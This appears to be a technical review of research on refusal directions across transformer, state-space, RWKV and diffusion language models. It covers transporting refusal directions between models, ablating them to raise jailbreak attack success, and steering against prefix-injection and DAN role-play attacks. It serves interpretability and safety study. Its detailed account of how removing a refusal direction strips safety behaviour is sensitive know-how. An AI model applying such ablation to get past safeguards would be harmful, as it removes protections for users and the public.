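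Comparing two perfect probes reveals little, so Bosco and Srinivasan made the test harder by using XSTest's eight categories of unsafe prompts, such as privacy, discrimination and figurative language. They left out one category at a time, refitted both probes and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the one left out. Both probes averaged 0.95. Discrimination was the hardest category, with 0.78 for Falcon Mamba's own probe and 0.75 for the one from Llama. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 across categories. Without discrimination the correlation was 0.85, and with Mistral as the source it stayed at 0.99.

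As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, so that Llama's activation for one prompt went with the target's activation for another. This ruined the transfer in every target:

| Target and test prompts | Correct pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Falcon Mamba, on 14 categories of harm from another collection, BeaverTails | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| RWKV-6 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
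| Zamba2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

### Removing the transported direction

To test causation, Bosco and Srinivasan computed a refusal direction in the source model as a difference in means, mapped it into the target model, and removed it there while the target answered plain harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify the replies. The attack success rates below are for ridge maps between three pairs of models, each tested both ways. For the random control, they put a random source direction through the same map and then removed its component along the target's refusal direction.

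| Source → target | No removal | Native direction | Transported direction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

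The transported direction had a much larger effect than the random control in all six cases. Its effect was weaker than the native direction's in the state-space models and stronger in the transformers, by 28.5 points in one case. Where it was stronger, 77% to 100% of the replies passed a coherence check, so incoherent text does not explain the difference.

Because ridge maps are very flexible, Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the test with a rotation. Removing the rotated Llama direction raised Falcon Mamba's attack success rate from 10.5% to 44.0%, and removing the rotated Mistral direction raised it to 45.0%. Removing Falcon Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, and the random control gave 9.0%. With 200 requests per condition, the difference between 44.0% and 41.5% is five replies, well within sampling error.

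Rotation worked less well for transfer into a transformer. When a rotation mapped Falcon Mamba's direction into Mistral, the judge marked 92.5% of the replies as unsafe, but only 3.0% were coherent. The removal strength, set for Falcon Mamba, was too high for Mistral. The causal claim for rotations is therefore based on transfers from transformers into the other designs.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried adding the direction to make a model refuse. On jailbreak prompts, a direction mapped from Llama cut Falcon Mamba's attack success rate from 97.0% to 28.5%, and one from Mistral cut it to 29.5%. Mapped directions had little effect on transformer targets, which the researchers attribute to where in the network they added the directions.

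### RWKV-6 and Zamba2

The rotation test's results varied more outside the pure state-space models. The figures below pool three runs, each with its own prompts and random direction. Llama is always the source model. In each target model, Bosco and Srinivasan intervened on a layer's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream.

| Target and site | No removal | Transported direction | Random control |
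|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-6, time-mixing output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In RWKV-6, Llama Guard rated the replies to a third of the requests unsafe even with the random direction. Many of these ratings may be wrong, because RWKV-6 often began with an apology after the intervention and then either complied or lapsed into repetition, which makes its replies hard to classify. A simple search for refusal phrases near the start of the reply gave 28.3% for the transported direction and 0.7% for the random one. Two people also labelled a sample without knowing which condition each reply came from. Among the replies they agreed on, they judged 60.7% harmful after the transported direction and 5.9% after the random one. The second figure is one reply out of 17, so it can't replace Llama Guard's 32.3%,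 but it suggests that the true gap between the two directions is wider than the table shows.

The same people checked Llama Guard on 97 replies from Falcon Mamba, and its labels matched theirs on 94.8%. In all five disagreements, Llama Guard had labelled a safe reply unsafe. Bosco and Srinivasan describe this bias as conservative, which is true when they test a defence, but in a removal test it can exaggerate the effect.

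Zamba2's Mamba layers gave the largest effect, although finding the right strength took a search. Bosco and Srinivasan first used a strength chosen for adding the direction. At that strength, 100% of replies with the transported direction and 85% with the random one were rated unsafe, but much of the text was incoherent. They then lowered the strength until at least 80% of the replies with the transported direction were coherent. At two-thirds of the strength they settled on, every reply was coherent, and 60.0% were rated unsafe with the transported direction compared with 5.0% with the random one, so the result doesn't depend on where they set the coherence threshold.

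At Zamba2's attention output, the confidence intervals for the transported and random directions overlap. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the refusal signal is in the Mamba layers because there are more of them. Zamba2 has 68 Mamba layers with separate weights, but it applies attention at only 13 places, which share two sets of weights. They summed the relative strength of the harm signal across each group, and the Mamba total was 6.9 times the attention total. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. They tested the attention site at the strength they had chosen for adding the direction, and the replies stayed fully coherent, so a stronger removal might have had a larger effect.

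### Why rescaling mattered

The rotation worked only after Bosco and Srinivasan rescaled every coordinate to the same spread. Without rescaling, the direction rotated from Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with Falcon Mamba's native direction, and the one from Mistral only 0.35. Removing either rotated direction barely changed the attack success rate. With rescaling, both similarities were 0.998.

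A Procrustes fit gives the most weight to the coordinates that vary most. If one coordinate has 100 times the spread of another in both models, it can contribute 10,000 times as much to the matrix that determines the rotation. A few such coordinates can determine the fit even if they are irrelevant to refusal.

Rescaling also means that the full map is not a pure rotation. Between the original activations, it is

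$$M = D_t\,R\,D_s^{-1}$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $D_s$ and $D_t$ are diagonal matrices that hold each coordinate's standard deviation in the source and the target. "Shared up to a rotation" therefore means up to a rotation and a separate stretch of every coordinate in both models.

The ablation formula indicates how much the cosine matters. Ablating a direction that has cosine $c$ with the native one leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of an activation's component along the native direction:

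| Cosine with the native direction | Component left after ablation |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 88% |
| 0.68 | 54% |
| 0.998 | 0.4% |

This fits the weak results without rescaling. It also means that at a cosine of 0.998, removing the transported direction is nearly the same as removing the native one. The 44.0% result therefore adds little information beyond the 41.5% result. How the rotation reached such a high cosine matters more.

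### Whether the rotation could have found the native direction by itself

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation "has no freedom to synthesize a direction". They write that their rotation "both proves the representations are shared and controls behavior". But the prompts used to fit a rotation determine where it sends the source model's direction.

The best rotation between two models can closely align their differences in means even if the models have only a clear gap between harmful and harmless prompts in common. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that for 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts, the gap between the two groups accounts for 5% of the variance in each model, and the other 95% is spread evenly over the 248 remaining dimensions that the prompts can span. The gap then has 13 times the variance of any other dimension. The best rotation must therefore bring the source's difference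 in means to a cosine of at least 0.98 with the target's, even if the models arrange the prompts within each group in completely unrelated ways.

The number of prompts also limits the claim that a rotation aligns the two spaces. After centring, 250 prompts span at most 249 of the 4,096 dimensions (6%), so the data do not determine the rest of the rotation.

The category test was meant to exclude this explanation, but it cannot. Bosco and Srinivasan reason that a map that had merely found the target's own axis "would not know which categories are hard for the target". But if the map turned Llama's probe into an exact copy of Falcon Mamba's, the two probes would give every prompt the same score, and so would have the same AUROC in every category, including the 0.78 for discrimination.

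Comparing the transported probe with Llama's probe in Llama would be more informative. If different categories are hard to classify in the two models, a transported probe that carries information from Llama should repeat some of the Llama probe's mistakes, whereas one that copies Falcon Mamba's native probe should repeat only that probe's mistakes.

RWKV-6's own detector missed harmful requests presented through the DAN persona. A Llama detector rotated into RWKV-6 failed in the same way, scoring 0.994 on plain requests and 0.000 on the disguised ones. In Llama itself, a detector did catch harmful requests presented through a persona, but it came from a different site and had seen disguised prompts in training, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result fits the idea that the rotated detector had become a copy of RWKV-6's own.

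The identical results from different sources are also ambiguous. Through ridge maps, the Llama and Mistral directions both gave exactly 36.5% in Falcon Mamba. This would be expected if all three models share a direction, but also if every map fitted on these prompts recovers Falcon Mamba's own direction.

The mismatched pairs do not settle the matter because Bosco and Srinivasan do not specify whether each harmful prompt was always paired with another harmful prompt. The scores of 0.33, 0.43, 0.51 and 0.52 suggest that it was not, since shuffling within each group should have left the probe near 1.00. They look like the result of shuffling all 250 prompts together, which would typically shrink the gap between the target's group means to about 6% of its length and make it as likely to point backwards as forwards. If so, the control shows that the fit has to pair harmful prompts with harmful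 ones, but not that it has to pair each request with itself.

The random control can't fill this gap either. Without its refusal component, it can only confirm that one axis in the target matters.

### The evidence that remains

Some of the findings don't depend on mapping directions between models. Removing Falcon Mamba's own refusal direction raised its attack success rate from 10.5% to 41.5%, so a model without attention can also have a single direction that strongly affects refusal. Falcon3-Mamba behaved the same way. This shows that transformers and state-space models organise refusal in a similar form, but not that they share one representation.

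In the ridge results, a direction mapped from Falcon Mamba had a much larger effect in Llama than Llama's own direction did, which would not happen if the mapped direction were an exact copy. The extra effect might come from the Falcon Mamba direction, or the map might have corrected a poor estimate of Llama's own direction. Another hint comes from tests with few labelled prompts, where a direction mapped from Llama detected an unseen kind of harm slightly better than a difference in means computed from the same prompts in Falcon Mamba.

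Even if the map transferred real information, it would not show whether the shared signal was harmfulness or refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan average activations over the tokens of the prompt, which mixes the positions where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal separately. Removing either signal could reduce refusals, and Bosco and Srinivasan did not run anything like the inversion test. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) warns more generally that a map between two networks can succeed by producing a small set of activations sufficient for a behaviour, so its success need not mean that the networks perform the task in the same way.

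### A follow-up among small transformers

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reused the rotation test on twelve transformers with 1 billion parameters. These came from three pretraining runs on the same data with different random seeds. Four copies of each pretrained model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The study has no state-space models, but its controls help in interpreting the results for Falcon Mamba.

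Chang and colleagues measured how often a model failed to refuse plain harmful requests. This share is $v_0$ with no intervention, $v_{\text{own}}$ after ablating the model's own direction and $v_{\text{tr}}$ after ablating a direction from another model. Their relative rise is

$$T = \frac{v_{\text{tr}} - v_0}{v_{\text{own}} - v_0}$$

so 1 means that the foreign direction removes refusal as fully as the native one. On average, $v_0$ was 0.264 and $v_{\text{own}}$ was 0.941.

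| Direction ablated in the target | Mean relative rise |
|---|---|
| From the same pretraining run, without a map | 1.007 |
| From another run, without a map | 0.003 |
| From another run, with a rotation | 0.903 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 |

The pretraining run evidently sets the coordinate system, and safety training barely changes it. Two copies of one run had refusal directions with an average cosine of 0.947, while directions from different runs were almost perpendicular. With a rotation, 11 of the 12 targets met a standard that Chang and colleagues had set in advance. The transported direction had to achieve at least half the native effect, and its relative rise had to exceed the mismatched control's by 0.3.

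Rescaling was unnecessary here, since the mean was 0.888 with it and 0.903 without it. This may be because the models share a design and therefore have similar coordinates with large spreads. Chang and colleagues also fitted the rotation differently, using 12,691 token positions from 512 harmful and harmless instructions.

About half of those positions belonged to the chat template, which is the same for every prompt. Refitting the rotation without the template tokens lowered the cosine between transported and native directions from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 in the targets from one of the runs. The match in those targets therefore depended on text that contains no request. It may still be real, because the models' refusal directions also come from template positions, but the choice of tokens can determine whether a rotation finds the refusal direction.

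The size of the effect did not follow the cosine either. In three targets, directions with a best cosine of about 0.5 had 90% to 120% of the native effect, while in three others, directions with a best cosine above 0.9 had 59% to 79%. Chang and colleagues explain the strong effects at low cosines by noting that removing part of the refusal signal may be enough to stop nearly all refusals, but they have no such explanation for the weaker effects at high cosines. They conclude that a rotation can transport the direction, but the transported direction is "not shown to be the target's own".

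### Punctuation, and a test without a map

Chang and colleagues also followed Zhao and colleagues in estimating a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, using models from 75 pretraining runs on 25 data collections. In 21 of the collections, models from different runs agreed almost perfectly on how prompts scored along this direction, with average correlations of 0.989 to 0.994. But in 71 of the 75 runs, the token that ended the instruction accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores. Of the harmful instructions used to estimate the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the agreement between models apparently reflected final punctuation rather than harm.

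The harmful instructions came partly from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, the same collections that Bosco and Srinivasan used for their refusal directions. Averaging over the prompt's tokens should reduce the effect of the last token. Their template-matched pairs protect the probe from differences such as punctuation, but they don't protect the refusal direction. Removing a punctuation signal alone would be unlikely to make a model stop refusing, but the signal could raise the cosine similarity between two models' directions.

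In another experiment, which used no maps between models, Chang and colleagues took two models from different pretraining runs and scored every jailbreak prompt along each model's own refusal direction. For each prompt, they then steered the first model along its own direction until its standardised score matched the second model's. If the scores play the same role in both models, the first should begin to refuse the prompts that the second refuses.

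The edit made the two models' refusal behavior considerably more alike. In the three pairs tested, the correlation between the models' rates of non-refusal across prompts rose from between 0.80 and 0.84 to between 0.89 and 0.90. Two copies of the same run reach 0.98, so the edit closed about 48% of the gap. Assigning the second model's scores to the wrong prompts made the models less alike than they were before the edit.

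Transfer by construction cannot explain this result, because the experiment does not transfer a direction from one model to the other. The same experiment is possible with Llama and Falcon Mamba, since it requires only a working refusal direction in each model, and both have one.

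## Where the signal can be read and where it controls behaviour

A refusal direction comes from activations at a particular point in a model, and the layers of Llama and Falcon Mamba have different parts. Even if the two models share a direction, anyone moving a monitor or a steering method between them must find where harmfulness is easiest to detect in the new model and where a change affects its replies, which can be two different places.

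### Harm inside the selective scan

Bosco and Srinivasan trained linear probes on each part of Falcon Mamba's selective scan, the recurrent update that replaces attention. They tested the probes on the template-matched prompts, which guard against surface cues.

| Part of the scan | What it controls or holds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\Delta_t$ | How much each token changes the state | 0.95 |
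| $B_t$ | What enters the state | 0.79 |
| $C_t$ | What the layer takes out of the state | 0.78 |
| Mixer output | The layer's finished output, before it joins the residual stream | 0.99 |

$B_t$ and $C_t$ may score lower partly because each has only 16 numbers in a Falcon Mamba layer, whereas the step size has 8,192, one per channel, and so gives a probe many more features to use. The layer also computes all three from its input, which already contains any information about the request that earlier layers have added. A high score at the step size therefore doesn't show that the step size helps the model recognise harm.

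To test whether the step size affects refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan replaced it with its overall average, so that it no longer varied with the text. A probe on the mixer output still scored 1.00, and the refusal rate went from 91.7% to 95.8%. Freezing $B_t$ instead gave a refusal rate of 83.3%. Each rate comes from only 24 replies (22, 23 and 20 refusals), so the test would have revealed a collapse in refusals but not a moderate change. Also, if the harm signal reaches the output by several routes, blocking one at a time will make each look unimportant. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the signal is redundant, and they describe the step size as a place to read harm, not the place that controls refusal.

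Models can also represent harm when they have little refusal behaviour to control. In five Mamba models without chat training, probes on the step size scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Codestral Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, scored 1.00 at its mixer output, but steering there never produced a coherent refusal.

### Other evidence on the step size

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar gap in Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, although they studied a simpler behaviour than refusal. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a step size. Some heads take an unusually large step at boundary tokens, such as newlines or the marker that starts a text. Jiang and Zhang selected heads that do this at the start marker. Removing the text-dependent part of their step size changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats (a unit of prediction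 error), while silencing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore matter to the model's predictions, but the signal used to select them has little effect on the loss.

Falcon Mamba, however, uses the original design, and the step size mattered more there. Setting it to zero raised the loss just after the start marker by 3.02 nats in a small model and 1.71 in a larger one, nearly as much as silencing the output. This is a drastic change because it stops the state from changing at all. Replacing the step size with its median, which is closer to what Bosco and Srinivasan did, raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats. This pattern did not hold on newlines, where random channels sometimes mattered more than the selected ones.

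Jiang and Zhang also chose heads by a second method. In the larger Mamba-2 model, the new set shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first, but silencing it damaged predictions after the start marker at least as much. So a probe can identify components that matter, but they may not be the only ones. Likewise, if steering refusal works at one site in Falcon Mamba, other sites may work just as well.

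In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied "delta-sensitive" activations by 5 or 2, delta being the step size, and report that benchmark scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models. This result is compatible with the freezing test and the idea that control lies in the output, because they scaled activations from the scan and left the step size itself alone. The selection criterion was also broad, since 668 of 768 candidates in the smallest Mamba qualified. In one comparison on an instruction-following benchmark, the steered and unsteered models both scored 72.5%, although Mohan and colleagues report a 17.5% gain on that benchmark elsewhere.

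They trace much of the bottleneck they were trying to relieve to the step size's learned bias, which is the same for every text. Freezing the step size at its average preserves this bias, as did the Mamba-2 intervention. Both experiments therefore suggest that the model can work without variation in the step size, but not that the step size doesn't matter.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

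The difference between reading and controlling isn't specific to Mamba. A probe needs a direction along which two groups overlap as little as possible. If both groups have the same spread, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear probe is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} r$$

where $r$ is the difference in means. The inverse gives extra weight to coordinates that vary little. Suppose that $r$ = (4, 1), and that the variance is 16 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The groups are then one standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two in the second. The best probe is (0.25, 4), which has a cosine of only 0.30 with $r$. Adding it to a harmless prompt's activation would mostly change the second coordinate and do little to move the prompt to where harmful prompts usually lie.

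Bosco and Srinivasan saw this kind of difference in Falcon Mamba. Their probe's direction detected harm well, but adding it did not control refusal, while adding the difference in means did. They also used different prompts for the two directions, training the probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous but computing the difference in means using ordinary Alpaca instructions.

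A difference in means can also fail to control behaviour as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer, about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference in means also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline fewer of the questions about invented things.

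The same method probably works for harmful requests because the difference between the groups of prompts includes refusal. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, Gemma answered most questions in both groups, so the difference between them contained little refusal to amplify.

Their main geometric result is weaker evidence. They report a cosine of 0.12 between a direction for detecting invented things and a direction for refusing, and values up to 0.20 in three other transformers. They built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words, averaging one list of words and subtracting the average of another. The lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If the words' weight vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, the overlap alone would give

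$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

So the cosine may reflect little more than the word lists. Galeone and colleagues conclude that it does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

In Zamba2, steering at the output of the Mamba layers controlled refusal, but a harm probe at the same location misclassified every harmless prompt that Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped in a jailbreak template. Training the probe on wrapped harmless prompts fixed this at the attention output but not at the Mamba output, so a detector can work poorly even where steering controls behaviour well.

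### The write site and the matched-magnitude control

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* had already tried steering vectors on Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan add a comparison of places within the layer.

The study focuses on the *write site*, where a layer's output can be read before the layer adds it to the residual stream. This is the mixer output in Falcon Mamba, the attention output in Llama and Mistral, and the time-mixing output in RWKV-6. The study tested steering against prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to begin its reply with agreeable words. If a probe flagged the prompt, steering added the refusal direction at several layers throughout the reply. Attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.0% in Falcon Mamba, from 98.0% to 14.0% in Mistral, from 25.0% to 0.0% in Llama and from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6.

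Steering in the residual stream with a direction from the residual stream did much worse. This could mean that the residual stream is a bad place to add a direction or a bad place to estimate one. Its activations are also much longer than a layer's fresh output, by a factor of 7.8 in Falcon Mamba and 27.9 in Mistral, so the same push is relatively weaker there. Bosco and Srinivasan separated these explanations by adding vectors of the same length in every condition, with 100 harmful requests in each:

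| Where they estimated the direction | Where they added it | Attack success, Falcon Mamba | Attack success, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

The effect depended on where the direction was estimated and barely on where it was added. The 100.0% unsafe rate overstates how often the model gave useful answers to harmful requests, because adding the direction made its text incoherent and the judge counted incoherent text as unsafe.

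For Falcon Mamba, simple arithmetic explains why the first two rows match. A Mamba layer adds only its mixer output $y$ to the stream $x$, so adding a vector $\alpha u$ before or after makes no difference:

$$x + (y + \alpha u) = (x + y) + \alpha u$$

Mistral is a meaningful test of whether the place of addition matters, because each of its layers has an MLP between the attention output and the end of the layer. The place makes little difference at one well-chosen strength, where the confidence intervals for 15.0% and 23.0% overlap. It may matter more at other strengths, where the two places sometimes gave different results, though neither was consistently higher.

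Further tests show that a write site need not mix information between tokens. The MLP processes each position separately, but steering at its output cut attack success from 100.0% to 0.0% in Mistral and from 27.5% to 2.5% in Llama. In Falcon Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan steered only the $Dx_t$ term, which bypasses the recurrent state. Attack success fell from 100.0% to 17.5%, although refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.3% to 43.3%. Each of these sites comes just before a layer adds to the residual stream, a step found in every model compared. The rule for finding a write site therefore has little to do with attention or recurrence, although the component's name changes between architectures.

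### Why residual-stream directions can still work

Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions in the residual stream, and those directions controlled refusal in 13 transformers, partly because the team applied them differently. Ablating a direction removes exactly the component that is present, so there is no strength to choose. When they added a direction, they did so at one layer and set its strength to the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

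Bosco and Srinivasan added a direction at each of eight layers, and these pushes accumulate in the residual stream. In Falcon Mamba, each push had length 4. If all eight pointed the same way, their total length would be 32, more than twice the stream's typical length of 13.8 at the layer where they measured it. If they were perpendicular, the total would be only $4\sqrt{8} \approx 11.3$. Directions estimated in the residual stream at nearby layers are likely to be similar, because each activation contains most of the previous one. Directions estimated from fresh outputs may differ more. The residual-stream directions could therefore have broken the text only because their total push was larger. Comparing the angles between layers, or steering at a single layer, would test this.

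Results with weaker pushes support the idea that the strength of the push is part of the problem. The table below shows attack success when Bosco and Srinivasan used directions estimated in the residual stream, with the share of coherent replies in brackets. Each figure comes from 40 requests.

| Push, as a share of the stream's length | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
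| None | 27.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 12.5% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 5% | 7.5% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 82.5% (100%) |
| 10% | 100% (72.5%) | 92.5% (100%) | 90.0% (100%) |
| 15% | 100% (0%) | 67.5% (87.5%) | 87.5% (85.0%) |
| 20% | 100% (0%) | 100% (2.5%) | 100% (7.5%) |

Llama has a usable range of push sizes, but it ends before 10%. Mistral and Falcon Mamba hardly have one. In Zamba2, a 20% push along a residual-stream direction cut attack success from 36.7% to 1.7%, and every reply was coherent. At 30%, attack success rose to 88.3% and nearly all the replies were still coherent, so the model was complying with the attack. An experiment that started with larger pushes would have missed the useful settings in both Llama and Zamba2.

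The result for RWKV-6 is harder to believe. Bosco and Srinivasan pushed its residual stream by about 2,000 units, four times the stream's length, and attack success stayed at exactly 47.5%. A random direction gave the same figure. They conclude that the residual stream is inert in this model. Yet a push of about 7 units at the time-mixing output, which feeds into the same stream, cut attack success to 17.5%. The next layer takes its input from the stream, so a change of 2,000 units should have had some effect. An edit that never reached the next layer would also leave attack success unchanged, and they would need to rule that out before calling the stream inert.

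A direction from the write site works over a wider range of strengths than one from the residual stream, but neither gives lasting control over a long reply. The replies above were all 64 tokens long. When Bosco and Srinivasan let Falcon Mamba write 256 tokens at the same steering strength, attack success under prefix injection was 17.5%, but only 10.5% of the replies were coherent. Weaker steering kept the text coherent but did not stop the attack, and the one stronger setting they tried left no coherent replies.

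### Role-play prompts and the direction they add

The clearest sign of a structural difference between architectures comes from role-play jailbreaks such as DAN. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated a *persona direction*, the change in activations when they wrapped a harmful request in such a prompt, and compared it with each model's refusal direction:

| Model | Cosine at the write site | Cosine in the residual stream |
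|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | −0.30 | Not reported |
| Falcon3-Mamba | −0.30 | Not reported |
| RWKV-6 | −0.49 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +0.08 | +0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.11 | +0.74 |

The first three models, which have negative values, differ from the transformers, which have large positive ones, in both architecture and measuring site, so these values don't establish that role-play works in opposite ways in the two groups. At the write site alone, the gap is much smaller. Mistral's cosine of −0.11 falls within the range of −0.49 to +0.02 that Bosco and Srinivasan found across the layers they tried in the non-transformers. They acknowledge that the split is between sites as much as between architectures. Measuring the residual stream in Falcon Mamba would fill the most important gap in the table.

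The residual stream might well raise the cosine in any architecture. If two unit vectors share one component and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is the fraction of their squared length that comes from that component. A cosine of 0.74 would then mean that the persona and refusal directions share 74% of their squared length. The shared component could be unrelated to both role-play and refusal. A few coordinates with very large values could produce it, and they may also be why Bosco and Srinivasan's rotations needed rescaling.

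In Mistral, the effect of an intervention depends on where it is applied. A strong role-play attack succeeded 97.0% of the time without intervention. At the attention output, adding the refusal direction lowered the success rate to 77.0%, removing the persona direction lowered it to 96.0%, and doing both lowered it to 5.0%. In the residual stream, doing both left the success rate at 100.0%. The cosine between the two directions there was 0.76, so removing the persona component from a push towards refusal leaves only $1 - 0.76^2$, or 42%, of the push along the refusal direction. At the attention output the cosine was −0.02, so practically all of the push remains.

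The non-transformers did not behave alike, even though their cosines were all negative. These are the attack success rates under role-play when Bosco and Srinivasan steered at each model's write site:

| Intervention | Falcon Mamba | RWKV-6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 19.0% |
| Add refusal | 38.0% | 8.0% |
| Remove persona | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| Both | 17.5% | 57.0% |

Removing the persona direction made steering more effective in Falcon Mamba and made RWKV-6 far easier to jailbreak. For this attack, a method tuned on one recurrent model failed on another, but the same pair of interventions worked in both Falcon Mamba and the transformer Mistral.

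## Refusal in diffusion language models

Llama, Falcon Mamba and RWKV-6 handle earlier text in different ways, but all three write a reply one token at a time. LLaDA, a diffusion model, drafts the whole reply at once and refines it over many steps. Shnaidman and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in this kind of model too. They also copied LLaDA's direction into Llama-3 8B, where it had no effect, and concluded that safety representations depend on the architecture. Their evidence for the direction within LLaDA is strong. The failed transfer is almost no evidence about what the two models share, because the researchers did not fit a map between the models' representations.

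### One pass over the prompt, many steps of writing

At each denoising step, LLaDA's input is the complete prompt followed by a partly masked reply. In the usual settings, it divides the reply into blocks and completes one block before starting the next.

In a causal model such as Llama, prompt tokens cannot attend to the reply, so the model computes their activations once and can reuse them for every new token. In LLaDA, prompt tokens can attend to the reply, so their activations change from step to step. Shnaidman and colleagues estimated the direction from a single pass over the prompt alone, with no reply or masks after it, although LLaDA never processes the prompt in quite this form when it writes an answer.

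The shortcut is reasonable because the model receives the whole request at every step, including the first, before it has generated any of the reply. Ablation also requires only the direction to stay constant across steps, because it removes whatever component lies along that direction, however strong. Adding the direction would require choosing a strength, and the right strength might change as the reply fills up.

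### What removal does to LLaDA and MMaDA

Shnaidman and colleagues tested three diffusion models: LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B-Instruct after further training on preferences, so the results from those two models are not independent. MMaDA also handles images.

They followed Arditi and colleagues' procedure, but discarded harmful prompts that the model did not refuse and chose the candidate direction whose removal made replies to 32 validation requests least safe, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The final test used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the second is the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe.

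| Direction removed | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97%, 99% | 98%, 100% | 26%, 50% |
| From a template token after the request | 0%, 16% | 7%, 19% | 16%, 31% |
| From a template token before the request | 4%, 19% | 6%, 20% | 12%, 25% |

In LLaDA, removing one direction eliminated stock refusals and raised the share of unsafe replies from 1% to 84%. The other 16% were still safe.

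MMaDA rarely refused even before the intervention, so there was less refusal to remove. Directions from almost any layer or token made its replies less safe, whereas only certain layers and tokens yielded an effective direction in both LLaDA models. Shnaidman and colleagues suggest that the intervention acts on a control direction even when a model does not refuse by default. MMaDA's safety may also be fragile enough that many different changes reduce it. Removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

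The estimate for MMaDA may also be noisier. If MMaDA refused training requests as rarely as test requests, discarding the ones it did not refuse would have left only about 33 of the 128 harmful prompts. With 32 validation requests and a safety rate near 50%, each candidate's score would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

All these tests remove the direction on harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues also added their directions to make models refuse harmless requests, and checked that removal barely changed other behaviour. Without such checks, it is harder to know how specific LLaDA's direction is to refusal. In one reply that Shnaidman and colleagues print, LLaDA-1.5 neither refuses nor answers the request, but gives unrelated instructions. Still, safe replies fell from 99 to 16, which is too large a drop to dismiss, and refusals almost disappeared.

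### Where and when the direction acts

Template tokens before the request cannot supply a refusal direction in a causal model, but they can in LLaDA, and this is the clearest difference between the two. In LLaDA, a direction from one of these tokens worked almost as well as one from after the request, with a difference of three safe replies in 100. Two-way attention evidently carries information about the request back to the start of the prompt.

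Shnaidman and colleagues also found that removing the direction only from the prompt had most of the effect of removing it everywhere, while removing it only from the reply had hardly any. This seems odd if the direction represents the act of refusing, which takes place in the reply. One possible explanation is that attention transforms information as it moves it, so the signal may lie along a different direction once it reaches the reply. Another is that the direction mainly represents the harmfulness of the request. These explanations can't be separated using the study's prompts, because the model refused every harmful prompt used to estimate the direction.

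Removing the direction in layers 1 to 16 left refusals close to their normal rate, while removing it in layers 9 to 24 had most of the full effect. Layers 17 to 24 therefore seem essential, which fits with the best direction coming from layer 23 of 32. Removing the direction in layers 25 to 32 alone had a much weaker effect, perhaps because the signal had already influenced other positions by then.

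Timing mattered as much as location. Shnaidman and colleagues removed the direction during only some of the denoising steps:

| Steps with removal | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| The first few steps of every block | Large fall, with diminishing returns from more steps |
| The first few steps of the first block only | About as large |
| One step at regular intervals | Intermediate |
| The last few steps of every block | Small, unless the range extends back to early steps |

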